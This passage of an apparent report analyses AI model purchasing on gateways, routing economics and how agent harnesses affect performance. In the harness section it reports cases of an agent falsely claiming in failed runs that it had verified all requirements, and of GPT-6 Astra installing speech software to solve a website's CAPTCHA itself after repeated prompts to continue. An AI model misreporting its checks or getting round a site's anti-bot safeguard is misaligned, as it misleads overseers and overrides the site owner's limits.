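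Some evidence supports the basic idea. Using data on Claude conversations and descriptions of business processes, the researchers found that the steps AI does are next to one another more often than chance would predict. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in processes where it did the neighbouring ones. People used AI less where the steps it could do were scattered through a process. These patterns suggest that firms already think in terms of sequences, but they don't show any firm crossing a threshold when a new model came out.

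### Requests that people don't make yet

The share of work in each difficulty band can also change. In the example with costly failures, hard projects weren't worth attempting with the old model. A sensible firm would have stopped sending them to the model, and its records would then show almost no demand for hard projects. Anyone who used those records to decide whether to buy a better model would conclude that the firm didn't need one.

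Suppose the new model's success leads people to send twice as many hard requests. In the original example, without the cost of failures, the old hundred requests and the five new ones would together be worth 401.5 units, more than double the previous 192.75. Better performance on existing requests accounts for less than half of that gain.

The growth of image generation on ChatGPT is the clearest case so far of an improvement creating its own demand. Nobody could have predicted it from people's requests for text. Researchers' use of Claude also suggests that a model's abilities shape demand, since they mostly bring it work it already does well.

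Some people also judge AI by an old model. In the 2025 newsletter *GPT-5s Are Alive*, TheZvi relays the complaint that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they had stayed on GPT-4o and didn't know which of the other models was better. They would have had little reason to try harder requests. Better models were already in the menu, so these people didn't necessarily need a new one.

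Lower costs can increase demand even when the type of work stays the same. A firm that used to have a lawyer review only its largest contracts may review all of them once each review takes half as long. Korinek and colleagues assume in their model that about half of the labour AI saves this way goes into doing more of the same task, but estimates of how strongly demand responds vary widely.

The argument that demand will adapt is easy to abuse, because a seller can always say that the important uses haven't appeared yet. It is more convincing when supported by a specific task that people already want done and a reason they don't ask AI to do it. A firm could keep a list of jobs that its staff tried with AI and gave up on, then retry them with each new model. If the new model succeeds at several, past requests are a poor guide to what staff will ask for next, but if it still fails at all of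 them, the firm has little reason to expect new demand from that release.

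## Which models buyers use for which tasks

A firm that pays by the token has a reason to ask how good a model each job needs. If it sends invoices to a cheap model and software bugs to an expensive one, those choices show how good a model it thinks each task needs. Purchases cover far more kinds of work than any benchmark does, and buyers bear the consequences of choosing badly. They can still misjudge, though. They may pay for ability that a task doesn't need, or save money on a model whose mistakes they haven't noticed yet.

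The best public records of which models buyers use come from gateways, services that connect developers to many companies' models through a single API. Switching models on a gateway can take one line of code, so habit and contracts hold buyers back less there than elsewhere.

### Cheap models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a gateway to about 400 models, publishes how many tokens the popular ones process. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, tracked these figures for about six weeks from early August. Roughly 80% of tokens went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models at $5 or more. The most expensive model with any real traffic cost about $10.

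The market looks less cheap if one sorts the same tokens by each model's output price.

| Price per million tokens | Share of tokens, by input price | Share of tokens, by output price |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 80% | 57% |
| $1 to $5 | 17% | 33% |
| $5 or more | 3.3% | 10.5% |

Output tokens cost more than input tokens on almost every model, and models that reason at length produce a lot of them. A buyer who compares only input prices may therefore pay more than expected.

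Selland traced an apparent collapse in demand for expensive models to a price cut on one model. The share of tokens in the $5-and-over tier fell from 6.1% to 2.4%, and the tier's volume fell by 34% while the whole market grew by 68%. But one vendor had cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week into a cheaper tier. At the old price, the top tier would have grown by 2%. Several expensive models also disappeared from the figures, but only because OpenRouter names just the 50 most-used models, and their successors had almost the same volume.

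So buyers used the most expensive models about as much as before and sent nearly all their additional work to cheaper ones. The hard jobs may have stayed on the expensive models while low prices drew in work nobody would have paid frontier prices for. Or some new hard jobs may have gone to cheaper models that do them badly, and token counts can't show which happened.

OpenRouter's weekly volume kept growing, from 74 trillion tokens in early August to more than 190 trillion by late October, according to the Christensen Institute. In the first week of December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, together processed 91 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Claude Opus 5.5, the most-used closed model, came fourth with 9.8 trillion. The top ten included a model that is free to use, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

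The popular models are also less capable than the best ones. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that the six models with most of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-August scored about 77% as high as the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, at a fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5. That percentage compares index scores, not the share of tasks the models can do. They may do as well as Fable 5 on an easy request and fail every time on a hard one.

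### Tokens and money on Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs an AI gateway for software that customers already use, and its monthly reports include spending as well as tokens. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens but received 14% of spending, while Anthropic alone received 64% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The other figures here come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for June, its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July, and an earlier edition (Vercel, 2026) for Anthropic's share in April.

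| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Later editions show the same movement in tokens. Heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open-weight share had passed 70% by the October edition. In November, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old.

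Price explains most of the difference between the token and spending shares. In August, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, and open-weight models for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending. The average closed token therefore cost (86/44) ÷ (14/56), or about 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight token, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculates in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. If all the tokens had cost the average closed price, total spending would have nearly doubled. Buyers saved less than that difference, though, because they wouldn't have bought many of those tokens at the higher price.

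Buyers often use the two kinds of model for the same type of work. Coding agents are the largest use of Vercel's gateway, and in July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of their tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending on them. A coding agent's tasks range from searching files for a function's name to working out why a payment system fails once a week, so one firm could sensibly use both kinds of model.

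Back-office work by agents costs the most per token. Its share of spending in July was about two and a half times its share of tokens. Personal assistants cost little per token. Vercel suggests that buyers pay more when a wrong answer would do more damage. This is plausible, since a payroll error does more harm than a poor restaurant suggestion. But firms may also watch prices less closely on jobs that use few tokens.

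Vercel goes too far in treating Anthropic's higher prices as a measure of what customers need that cheap models can't do. In July, Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth. Even easy requests are therefore expensive to send to Anthropic, and they count towards its 64% share of spending along with the hard ones. Vercel also values every request at list price, so the spending shares ignore any discounts that large customers negotiate.

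### Buyers who try the best and then step down

Buyers' choices within one company's range are better evidence of what they think they need. Claude Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, after US export controls had interrupted sales for three weeks. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July were new to it. It accounted for 13.2% of spending on Vercel's gateway that month and 4.9% in August, when nine in ten of its users cut back. More of them moved to Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token as Fable 5, than to any other model. They had evidently wanted something better than an ordinary model, but most didn't think the extra ability was worth double the price.

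OpenAI's customers were quicker to pay for the top model. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models within two days of reaching the gateway in September. Over roughly the next two weeks, Astra and Sol together processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens and accounted for 71% of spending, according to Kitson. Some of that spending was surely from people trying out a new release. Astra's share of spending then stayed between 28% and 39% until the figures end in mid-September. That is too short a time to know whether these customers would later move to a cheaper model, as Fable 5's did.

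Firms are still working out which model suits which job. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A quarter of these teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. Most of the teams that paid more had been using very cheap models, and some had presumably found that a cheap model wasn't good enough.

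Larger users also spread their work across more models. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, while small users mostly stuck to one. Testing that many models takes time, and only firms with large AI bills save enough money to justify it.

### Who is missing from the gateways

Gateways handle a small part of the market. In the autumn of 2025, OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API averaged 8.6 trillion, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Gateway figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as monthly ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Gateway users probably want to compare models and switch between them, so the figures probably exaggerate how willing the average buyer is to use a cheap model.

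However, gateways miss a lot of open-weight use as well. Lambert (2026) notes in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for other firms, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have adapted. OpenRouter's entire traffic in late October was about 27 trillion tokens a day. Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to both open-weight and closed models through their cloud services, but Lambert could find no breakdown by model type from either company. He considers every available measure of open-weight use very imprecise.

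Large companies seem to be moving the same way from a lower starting point. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November on the gateway run by Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses. Databricks counts only the models it hosts itself, so the figure leaves out traffic that its gateway sends to outside providers. On Vercel's gateway, only one in eight enterprise customers had run an open-weight model in June, when such models processed 29% of all tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives this figure and warns against treating a single gateway as the market. A few heavy users can greatly change a gateway's token share.

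Payment records avoid some of these problems because they include direct purchases. Ramp, a corporate-card company, tracks its American business customers' spending on AI. In August, Fortune (2026) described the shift towards Chinese open-weight models in Ramp's data as minor, with Anthropic and OpenAI still dominant. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that four expensive model lines (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier.

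Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and that these businesses are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The 69.5% therefore mostly reflects what software engineers at a few rich companies think their work needs. Customer service grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects it to rely on faster and cheaper models.

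### How quickly the balance changed

By contrast, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found in the same kind of data from a year earlier that closed models processed 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and took more than 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones but scored only about 10% higher on major benchmarks, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

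Nagle and Yue found that many buyers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculated that moving those buyers to the better open model would cut average prices by over 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. That is a large extrapolation, since their data came from OpenRouter, which had just under 1% of the market. Their other methods gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They note that buyers may have had good reasons that prices and benchmarks don't capture, such as distrust of a foreign developer or software built around one company's model.

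By June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be matched to a named model, according to Tunguz. Low prices alone can't explain their rise, because they were already cheap. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's price list, found that the typical closed model costs 5.6 times as much as the typical open one and that this ratio hasn't measurably changed since 2023.

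The most likely explanation is that open-weight models became good enough for agents, which use far more tokens than chat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both built for long agent tasks, came out in the summer of 2026. They were the first open-weight models to account for a noticeable share of Vercel's spending, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Buyers were willing to pay a higher price for more capable open-weight models.

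Much of the change in shares, though, came from new work rather than from customers leaving closed models. OpenRouter's traffic grew about tenfold between late 2025 and August 2026. If closed models kept about 31% of it, their token volume still rose roughly fourfold. Vercel found that demand for Kimi K3 was also mostly new, since use of Moonshot's older models barely fell. The puzzle that Nagle and Yue identified may therefore persist among buyers who haven't moved their old workloads.

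### How Claude's users choose a model

Gateway figures rarely show what a request was about. Anthropic labels samples of conversations, so it can see which models are used for which tasks. At the time of its March study, its main models were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of ability and price.

Paying users of Claude's chat product chose Opus for 51% of conversations overall, 55% of those about computing and mathematics, and 45% of those about education. They had to select it themselves, because Sonnet was the default. The ten-point gap between computing and education is consistent with people matching the model to the task, but it is small. These users pay a flat subscription, so Opus costs them nothing extra until they reach a usage limit. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet may already handle most educational requests well, or that students may be more careful about their limits.

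Developers who pay by the token adjust their choice of model to the wage value of a task more than chat users do. For every additional $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task, the share of requests that go to Opus rises by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points through the API. Opus's share is therefore about 6 points higher in chat, and 11 points higher through the API, for a task from a $60-an-hour job than for one from a $20-an-hour job. So even developers choose mostly for reasons other than the wage value of the work. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because well-paid jobs also include tasks that any model can help with, such as rescheduling a lawyer's meetings.

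The product seems to make a larger difference than the task. In the data Anthropic published in June, Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Access probably explains some of this gap, since the 51% in March covered only paying users, whereas the 10% appears to include everyone, and many people on free accounts may have been unable to choose Opus. The rest is easier to explain by the work itself, because a programmer who hands over an hour-long job and gets back something broken loses far more than someone who has to ask for a recipe twice.

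### How a router works

Most people won't compare thirty models, or even three, before they ask a question. A router does it for them. It can be as simple as a fixed rule, like the one with which Kasnesis and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 5 for planning and coding. A more general router has to deal with each request as it comes:

1. It estimates how difficult the request is. A small classifier might use the length, the subject and the results of similar requests in the past.
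2. It chooses the cheapest model that is likely to succeed. The company can set priorities for cost, speed and performance, and can exclude providers it doesn't trust with its data, as Mills (2026) describes in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*.
3. It checks the answer. A program can run code or add up the figures in a table, and another model can grade a piece of writing.
4. If the answer fails the check, the router escalates the request to a stronger model or to a person.

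Simple routers do only the first two steps, so they depend entirely on the estimate. Suvarna and colleagues found that small models are overconfident, which is a reason not to have them make it. Other routers skip the estimate, send every request to the cheap model first and rely on the check.

A hypothetical example illustrates the value of the check. A firm has 1,000 requests. A small model costs 1 cent per request, a large one 10 cents, and a check 1 cent. The small model answers 900 requests correctly. The large one answers the same 900 correctly, plus 70 of the other 100. The check passes 95% of the small model's right answers and flags 70% of its wrong ones.

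| Arrangement | Cost | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $10.00 | 900 |
| Small model first, then check and escalate | $31.50 | 949 |
| Large model only | $100.00 | 970 |

The router escalates 115 requests, 45 of them needlessly. It also gives users 30 wrong answers, and the large model would have answered 21 of those requests correctly. Compared with using the large model for everything, the firm saves $68.50 but gets 21 fewer right answers, a saving of about $3.26 for each one lost. That is a good trade for product descriptions but a very bad one for payments to suppliers.

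Routing saves less money when the work is harder. If the small model got only half of the requests right and the check were equally good, the router would escalate 375 requests, the cost would rise to $57.50, and 150 wrong answers would reach the user, five times as many as before.

Routing adds another cost in long agent sessions. Providers usually charge less for text their model has recently processed, so as a conversation grows, the buyer pays full price mainly for the new text. If the router switches models halfway, the new model has to process the whole conversation so far, and the buyer pays full price for all of it.

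Companies have different reasons for trying this. Meta is reportedly building a router called Switchboard, which it may use to reduce its AI costs. Palantir's chief architect told Mills that others care more about control of their data or want models adapted to their business. Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, so it evidently expects the business to last.

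Databricks matches models to tasks more systematically than most companies. It built a coding benchmark from its own engineers' completed changes to a codebase of several million lines, and it compares models by pass rate, speed and cost per task. It also sells Smart Routing, a feature that picks a model for each coding task, and advertises it as matching frontier quality at 30% lower cost. That figure comes from the seller and covers only coding, and a firm with messier code or weaker tests could do worse. Coding also suits routers unusually well because a computer can check the result by running it, whereas a router for legal letters would have to rely on another model's assessment.

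The benchmark is worth copying. Selland proposes a similar test for other business work, such as extracting fields from documents, in which a firm takes real jobs, sets the standard for success in advance, and tries cheaper and cheaper models until one fails. Until firms do this, their purchases won't show whether they needed the models they chose.

### How frontier abilities become cheap

Buyers who never pay for a frontier model still benefit from one eventually. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For instance, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Tunguz (2026) gives a slightly slower general rate of roughly tenfold a year.

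As prices fall, routine work that is too expensive to give to a model now becomes worth giving to one later. Suppose a frontier model can do a job for $10, but the job is worth only $2 to the firm. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, using the model becomes worthwhile after about seven and a half months. If the job were worth $100, the firm should use the model immediately. This is one reason engineers and lawyers tend to be the first customers for a new capability, while everyone else gets it later in a cheaper product.

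The cheaper product often comes from the same company. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. At the time, Astra had been on Vercel's gateway for only about two months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and cites a similar figure of four months from Epoch. In September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. But the gap doesn't shrink steadily. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the best closed model's lead in public votes grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

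Buyers have to switch models to get these savings. The Stochastic Parrot found no clear trend since 2023 in the listed price per token of either open or closed models. New models cost about as much as old ones did, but they can do more, and the cheap ones can do what only expensive ones could before. A firm that set up its invoice system on one model in 2025 and never reconsidered that choice may have saved very little. Switching also takes work, because the firm has to test again with each change of model, and a half-life of six weeks would mean testing all the time.

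Buyers' bills can rise even when prices fall. In July the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6%, but customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more. Models with equal benchmark scores can also perform differently on a given task, because a general index can miss a weakness such as Gemma4 26B's trouble with unfamiliar coding rules.

### Whether cheap models undermine the frontier

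Frontier developers need enough customers at high prices to recover their training costs, and Tunguz argues that this is getting harder. If a cheap model remains good enough for most work, each new frontier model should win less of the market than the one before, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars may not pay for itself. Mills argues that routers could also reduce the profit on expensive models, because they treat models as interchangeable.

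Ramp's figures give this argument some support. The average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, while their total spending on AI rose by only 1.65% in October. Spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by 0.5% and on OpenAI's by 2.1%. Those are small increases for companies that have promised investors rapid growth, though one month of data is weak evidence.

Spending, however, has not shifted to open-weight models as much as token use has. Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026, while the open-weight share of tokens rose from under 10% to 56%. Tunguz also accepts that the best available model is worth its price for jobs such as software architecture and security design. Some people in the routing business expect frontier developers to gain from it. Matan Grinberg, who runs the routing company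 Factory AI, told Mills that routers also introduce more users to those developers' models.

Progress in cheap models may depend on continued investment in frontier ones. In July, Tunguz raised the possibility that closed models drive the whole industry forward. A developer can train a small model partly on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and it's easier to aim for an ability that another developer has shown to be possible. If that accounts for most of the progress in cheap models, they would soon improve more slowly if frontier progress slowed. But the leading Chinese laboratories also do a good deal of original research. The steady four-month lag is consistent with either dependence on frontier models or independent progress, and nobody outside those laboratories knows how far they would get alone.

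Both positions can be true, since cheap models may depend on expensive research and also take away the customers who pay for it. Developers' earnings before others catch up then matter a great deal, and by Tunguz's count a frontier model holds the lead for only about 41 days. But a developer can keep customers who leave one of its models. Most teams that cut back on Fable 5 stayed with Anthropic, whose share of Vercel's spending fell by only about one point that month because so much of the work moved to Opus 5.

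A developer can therefore survive short-lived models if it always has the next one ready, along with a cheaper version. Its revenue is still fragile because a few firms provide much of it. If engineers at the top 1% of Ramp's customers decided that Kimi or GLM was good enough for most of their code, Anthropic and OpenAI could lose a large part of their business revenue even if almost all of their customers stayed.

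## What a harness adds to an unchanged model

After choosing a model, a firm still has to choose a harness to run it, and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, divides a harness's work into three procedures: building the model's input text, carrying out the action the model chooses, and deciding when to stop. If the harness leaves out a file or stops too soon, the job can fail even though the model's choices were sensible given its input.

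### A mailbox of invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk has 40 supplier invoices in a mailbox at the end of November. The clerk has to match each one to a purchase order and the payment records, and find the reason for any mismatch.

With a bare chat model, the clerk copies an invoice and its order into the chat window and asks whether they match. The model correctly finds that the supplier billed for 12 chairs when the order was for 10. That helps, but the clerk still has to open 40 emails, find 40 orders and write down 40 results. Even a stronger model would leave the clerk with this work, and it would miss any corrected invoice the supplier sent the next day unless the clerk pasted that in too.

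### Context and tools

A harness can collect this material itself. For each invoice, it combines the company's rules, the invoice, the order and the supplier's recent emails into one text for the model. This goes wrong if the harness misses the corrected invoice, or includes so much that the important line is hard to find. On long jobs, many harnesses also shorten older material to make room, and may drop a detail that matters later. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 runs, Nanobot replaced the result of a tool call with a note about shortening before the model saw the result.

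A little context at the start can help more than elaborate instructions. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote a harness to raise its score on command-line tasks. The first six versions changed the instructions, how the agent finished or how results were handled, and all scored worse than the original. The seventh did better by adding a description of the computer's environment before the model's first call. The equivalent for the clerk would be a list of suppliers and a note of where the company keeps its orders.

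Tools let the model search the mailbox, open attachments, look up orders and fill in a spreadsheet. The clerk no longer has to copy anything, but the model may now call a tool that doesn't exist or leave out information a tool requires.

Yao and colleagues found a clear mismatch between a model and a harness's tools. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness but 25.9 in Goose. In the 261 Goose runs they inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, and 68 of these were attempts to read a file. Other models read the same files through Goose's command line. The calls to missing tools occurred in only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap.

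Tools also let a model do damage. An agent that can send payments may pay the wrong supplier, but if it can only draft them, it will at worst waste a clerk's time.

### Memory and planning

Memory carries information from one session to the next. If the clerk explains in November that one supplier bills delivery separately, the harness can save a note and add it to the context in December. The note may be wrong or out of date by then, or the harness may fail to find it.

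Few experiments measure memory across working sessions. The closest is a test by Lee and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new cases, such as predicting a criminal charge from a description of the facts. The model got 27.4% right with no examples and 40.8% with all of them in its context. The best harness reached 48.6% with slightly less text by selecting examples that resembled the new case and placing similar ones with different labels side by side. Past bookkeeping decisions could help the clerk's assistant in the same way, although a firm's old records may contain errors, unlike the labels in this test.

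For planning, the harness turns the request into a list of steps and keeps that list in the model's context. The list for the mailbox might start with finding every invoice, then replacing those a supplier has corrected. Without a list, an agent might stop after 25 invoices and write a summary as if it had finished. The list can become outdated if the agent finds new information and doesn't update it. Some harnesses store written procedures called skills, such as the firm's month-end routine, and load one only when the model selects it.

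### Checks, retries and stopping

A good check compares the output with something the model didn't produce. For the mailbox, a program could confirm that each of the 40 invoices appears exactly once and that the totals agree with the ledger, then send any discrepancies back to the model. Asking the model to review its own work is easier but much less reliable. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026), an account of work at the agent-software company LangChain, reports that the most common failure was an agent rereading its own code, deciding it looked fine and stopping.

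In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent wrote final reports on 35 of them and wrongly claimed in every one that it had verified all the requirements. OpenJiuwen reminds the agent to check each requirement before finishing, but the reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs the researchers read. In one task, the agent had to reproduce a games console's video output exactly. It measured no difference only because it had compared two different frames, and 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

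Yao and colleagues describe a similar failure in office work. An agent had to collect documents from participants, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in a harness called Hermes, saved only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had saved and found no problem, since the missing file wasn't among them. The clerk's agent could make the same mistake if it checked its totals against its own incomplete list of invoices, so the check has to start from the mailbox.

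People have to check whatever a program can't, which can cost far more than the AI. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced verified secure software fixes for about $10 each. The same run required roughly $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which fixes were secure without reading them all.

A harness has to detect when a step fails, then let the model try again, stop the job or ask a person. Li and colleagues compared two runs in which Kimi K3 had to move text in a picture, and the same programming mistake froze the image editor both times. One harness, PI, sets no time limit on commands by default, so it waited until the task's 40-minute deadline passed. The other, OpenJiuwen, cut the command off after five minutes and reported the timeout, and the model then found its mistake and finished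 the job.

A harness can also make a model too persistent. In a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In all three harnesses that the researchers compared, the model asked the user to solve it. But openJiuwen automatically sent it messages to continue, and after the second one the model installed speech-recognition software and solved the audio version itself. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the website's owner would presumably object. For the clerk, repeating a failed search is harmless, but repeating a payment that only seemed to fail could pay a supplier twice. An email announcing new bank details should go to a person, however confident the model is.

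### When several agents beat one

The clerk's harness could also use orchestration, with one agent for each supplier and a coordinator that combines their reports. Each agent gets a smaller job and less text to read. However, an agent sees only its own share of the mailbox, so it may not notice when one supplier resends another's invoice under a new company name.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. On a game that required planning a sequence of steps, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.)

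Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination took just as much work. By the researchers' measure, agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

The equal budget makes the comparison of designs fair, but it also means that each agent in a team had less computing to use. A firm willing to pay for more computing might get more from a team. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The model was better at choosing among designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back.

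The clerk's work divides well by supplier, but a single agent probably already matches most invoices correctly. One agent to match the invoices and a program to check the totals would be a sensible first attempt. A single agent with a library of skills may also be enough for more varied work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that such an agent can come close to the performance of several agents while using far fewer tokens, until its library contains too many easily confused skills.

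Adding copies of the same model is less promising. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding copies improved results on reasoning questions up to a point, then made them sharply worse. Very small models did worse with any added copies. However, the models tested are now old.

### Adding one part at a time

Most comparisons change the whole harness at once, so it is hard to know which part helped. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal harness and added parts separately. They tested two open-weight models on 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent has to write a complete program that behaves like an existing one.

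| Part added | Change in score, Qwen3.7-Max | Change in score, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Change in input tokens (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points | +8%, +19% |
| Task list | Small gain | Small gain | +21%, +4% |
| Shortening of old context | −4.9 points | −3.9 points | −54%, −77% |
| Helper agents for general software roles | Lower | Lower | +10%, +52% |
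| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points | +7%, −10% |
| All parts together, including skills | +7.4 points | +6.2 points | +16%, +7% |

The gains from the harness's parts don't simply add up. For Qwen, the tools and the task-specific helpers added a total of 10.5 points when tested separately, but the full harness added only 7.4.

The two kinds of helper agent had opposite effects. The general ones had roles such as architecture design and test generation, and their work often didn't fit the detailed requirements. The task-specific ones studied the existing program, compared its behaviour with the new version and reviewed the result before submission. In one task, the minimal harness ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and the version it built passed 25% of the tests. The full harness ran the original 43 times, and its version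 passed 68%.

This is good evidence that a division of labour designed around the job can help. But the researchers tested these helpers on the kind of task they had designed them for, so an accounts department couldn't expect the same gain from installing them and would need helpers designed around invoices.

Shortening old context greatly reduced token use but also lowered the score, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later. Shortening may work better when an agent processes invoices from a mailbox, because it can discard most of one invoice before starting the next.

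### The same model in different harnesses

In the best-known experiment with a fixed model, LangChain kept GPT-5.2-Codex and changed only the harness of its coding agent. The agent's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, equivalent to about 12 more tasks.

LangChain used AI agents to analyse records of failed runs, then changed the harness to deal with the problems they found. The new version included instructions to plan, build, test and fix the work. When the model was about to finish, the harness stopped it and displayed a reminder to test the work against the original request. The harness also provided a description of the computer's folders and tools, warnings when time was running out, and a suggestion to try a new approach after many edits to the same file.

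Another change, to how much the agent reasoned at each step, was specific to the benchmark's time limits. With the most reasoning at every step, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%. It scored 63.6% with somewhat less reasoning, and 66.5% when it used the most reasoning only for planning and final checks. Trivedy doesn't separate the effects of the other changes. LangChain tuned the harness on the same tasks it used for the final score, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

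Other comparisons hold the model fixed in the same way.

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.9% (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 49.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 81.8% (ForgeCode) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.9% (OpenHands) | 37.6% (Meta-Harness) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Mobile | 2% (OpenCode) | 12% (Cursor) |
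| GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs, working code | 62.6% (Codex) | 84.9% (Cursor) |

The GPT-5 scores come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The other Terminal-Bench scores come from Lee and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. Most of these pairs compare the best and worst of several harnesses, so they exaggerate what a typical buyer would gain by switching. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in different harnesses across nine benchmarks, has also shown that the choice of harness affects both accuracy and cost.

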